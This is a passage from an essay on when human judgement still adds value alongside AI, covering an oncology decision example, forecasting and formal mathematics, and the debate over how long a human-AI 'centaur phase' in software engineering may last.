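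Incentives such as a lower tax on wages might persuade a hospital to keep more radiologists, but they can't make the radiologists' corrections more accurate than the software's answers. The same AI program may also replace one worker's skill while extending another's. AI Consult, for example, gives clinical officers some of the advice they might otherwise seek from a doctor. A rule that favours "augmentation" would therefore have to specify which workers' skills should be extended.

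### Four things a person may supply

Suppose a woman has had surgery for breast cancer and must decide whether to have chemotherapy. A program recommends the medically better option in 95 of 100 such cases, and no oncologist gets more than 80 right. There are still four things that a person might supply:

| Contribution | In this case | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Recognising a wrong recommendation | A program whose errors no oncologist can spot |
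| Private information | Knowing that the patient has stopped taking a drug | Giving the program the same facts |
| Goals | Weighing a longer life against the side effects | Nothing, if the decision is to remain the patient's |
| Accountability | Answering for any harm | A law that makes the company answer |

Better AI most directly reduces the need for human accuracy. As calculated earlier, if the oncologist's errors are independent of the program's, she must be right in more than 83 per cent of their disagreements to improve on it. Few people could do that without some sign of when the program is wrong. She may still catch an absurd recommendation, such as one based on another patient's scan, but these errors should also become rarer as the software improves.

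The oncologist's private information can help even when she is a worse judge than the program. Suppose three of the program's five errors happen because the patient told her something that is missing from the record. If she overrides the program only in those three cases, the pair gets 98 right. Suppose she also overrides it ten times on a hunch. Only two errors are left, so even if she corrects both, she changes eight right answers to wrong ones and the total falls to 92. A sensible rule for her would be to override the program only when she knows something that is missing from the record.

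A more capable program can ask a patient better questions, but intelligence alone does not give it facts that nobody has recorded. The human advantage therefore depends on who has access to which information. People may also have reasons to keep their knowledge to themselves. Brynjolfsson points out that the knowledge in a worker's head gives her bargaining power, which she loses once her employer can store that knowledge in a machine.

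Goals are different because accuracy does not settle them. Chemotherapy might raise a patient's chance of surviving ten years by three percentage points but leave her fingers numb. If she is a violinist, she may reasonably refuse. A good enough program might predict her refusal better than her oncologist could, but the prediction does not make the decision for her, and she might change her mind after hearing the figures. This protects the patient's part in the decision but does little to protect the oncologist's job, because the patient could tell the program what she wants.

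Accountability depends more on law than on ability. However accurate the program becomes, it can't lose a medical licence or pay compensation. Someone else must be accountable, but that could be the company that sells the program. Requiring the oncologist to sign is fair only if she can tell when to refuse. Otherwise she becomes what Elish called a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a decision she could not improve.

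### Forecasting and mathematics

Recent work on forecasting suggests that the need for human accuracy is already shrinking. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, adding a person never improved on the best model, and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found little natural scope for pairing a person with an AI to improve accuracy. Both results concern how accurately a question is answered once someone has chosen it. An investor still has to decide which ventures she wants forecasts for and how much she is willing to lose.

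Mathematics separates these contributions more clearly. If a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, a program such as Lean can verify every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that found the proof. Human judgement then adds little to the proof's correctness, but somebody must still check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and decide which theorems are worth proving. A better AI can help with both, and may come to check formal statements more reliably than people do. But which theorems are worth proving depends partly on what mathematicians want to understand, so it is less clear what it would mean for an AI to judge that more accurately.

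### How long the mixed phase in software may last

Some leaders of AI companies expect that AI will soon outgrow human help in programming, as it did in chess. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said, "We're already in our centaur phase for software". Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering* reports that he thinks demand for engineers may even rise during this phase, but that the phase "may be very brief". Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) interprets that as perhaps only a few years. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, went further, saying that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year, Fortune reported in February 2026.

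Both men know the technology well and work for a company that sells it. Their forecasts are also about different things. An employer can drop a job title while the same people keep doing similar work, and companies can still employ engineers for other tasks even if an AI writes code better than they do.

Turkovic (2026), in a blog post, accepts that senior engineers at AI companies now spend less time writing code line by line, but objects that Amodei confuses writing code with software engineering. Engineers also have to find out what a customer needs, decide which faults are tolerable and take responsibility when a system fails. *Software's Centaur Era* argues on economic grounds that even if AI surpasses people at writing software, the jobs may change without disappearing, unless there is nothing left for a person to contribute.

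The comparison with chess therefore supports Amodei on one point, that human corrections can stop improving a machine's work within about a decade, and perhaps sooner when the machine improves faster. It is weak on his other points because the rules of chess define winning, while a programmer's customer may not know what she wants until she has tried a first version, and may mention a crucial requirement only in conversation. An agent could hold that conversation too, so humans may not always be needed for this work, but the agent would need access to the customer and her trust as well as coding skill.

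Freestyle chess allowed a direct comparison because machines could enter alone, and one finished first in 2007. Software companies could run a similar test by giving the same customer requests to agents working with and without an engineer. Customers could then use the products for several months without knowing which was which. The test would need to last that long because many software faults appear only when somebody has to change the software.
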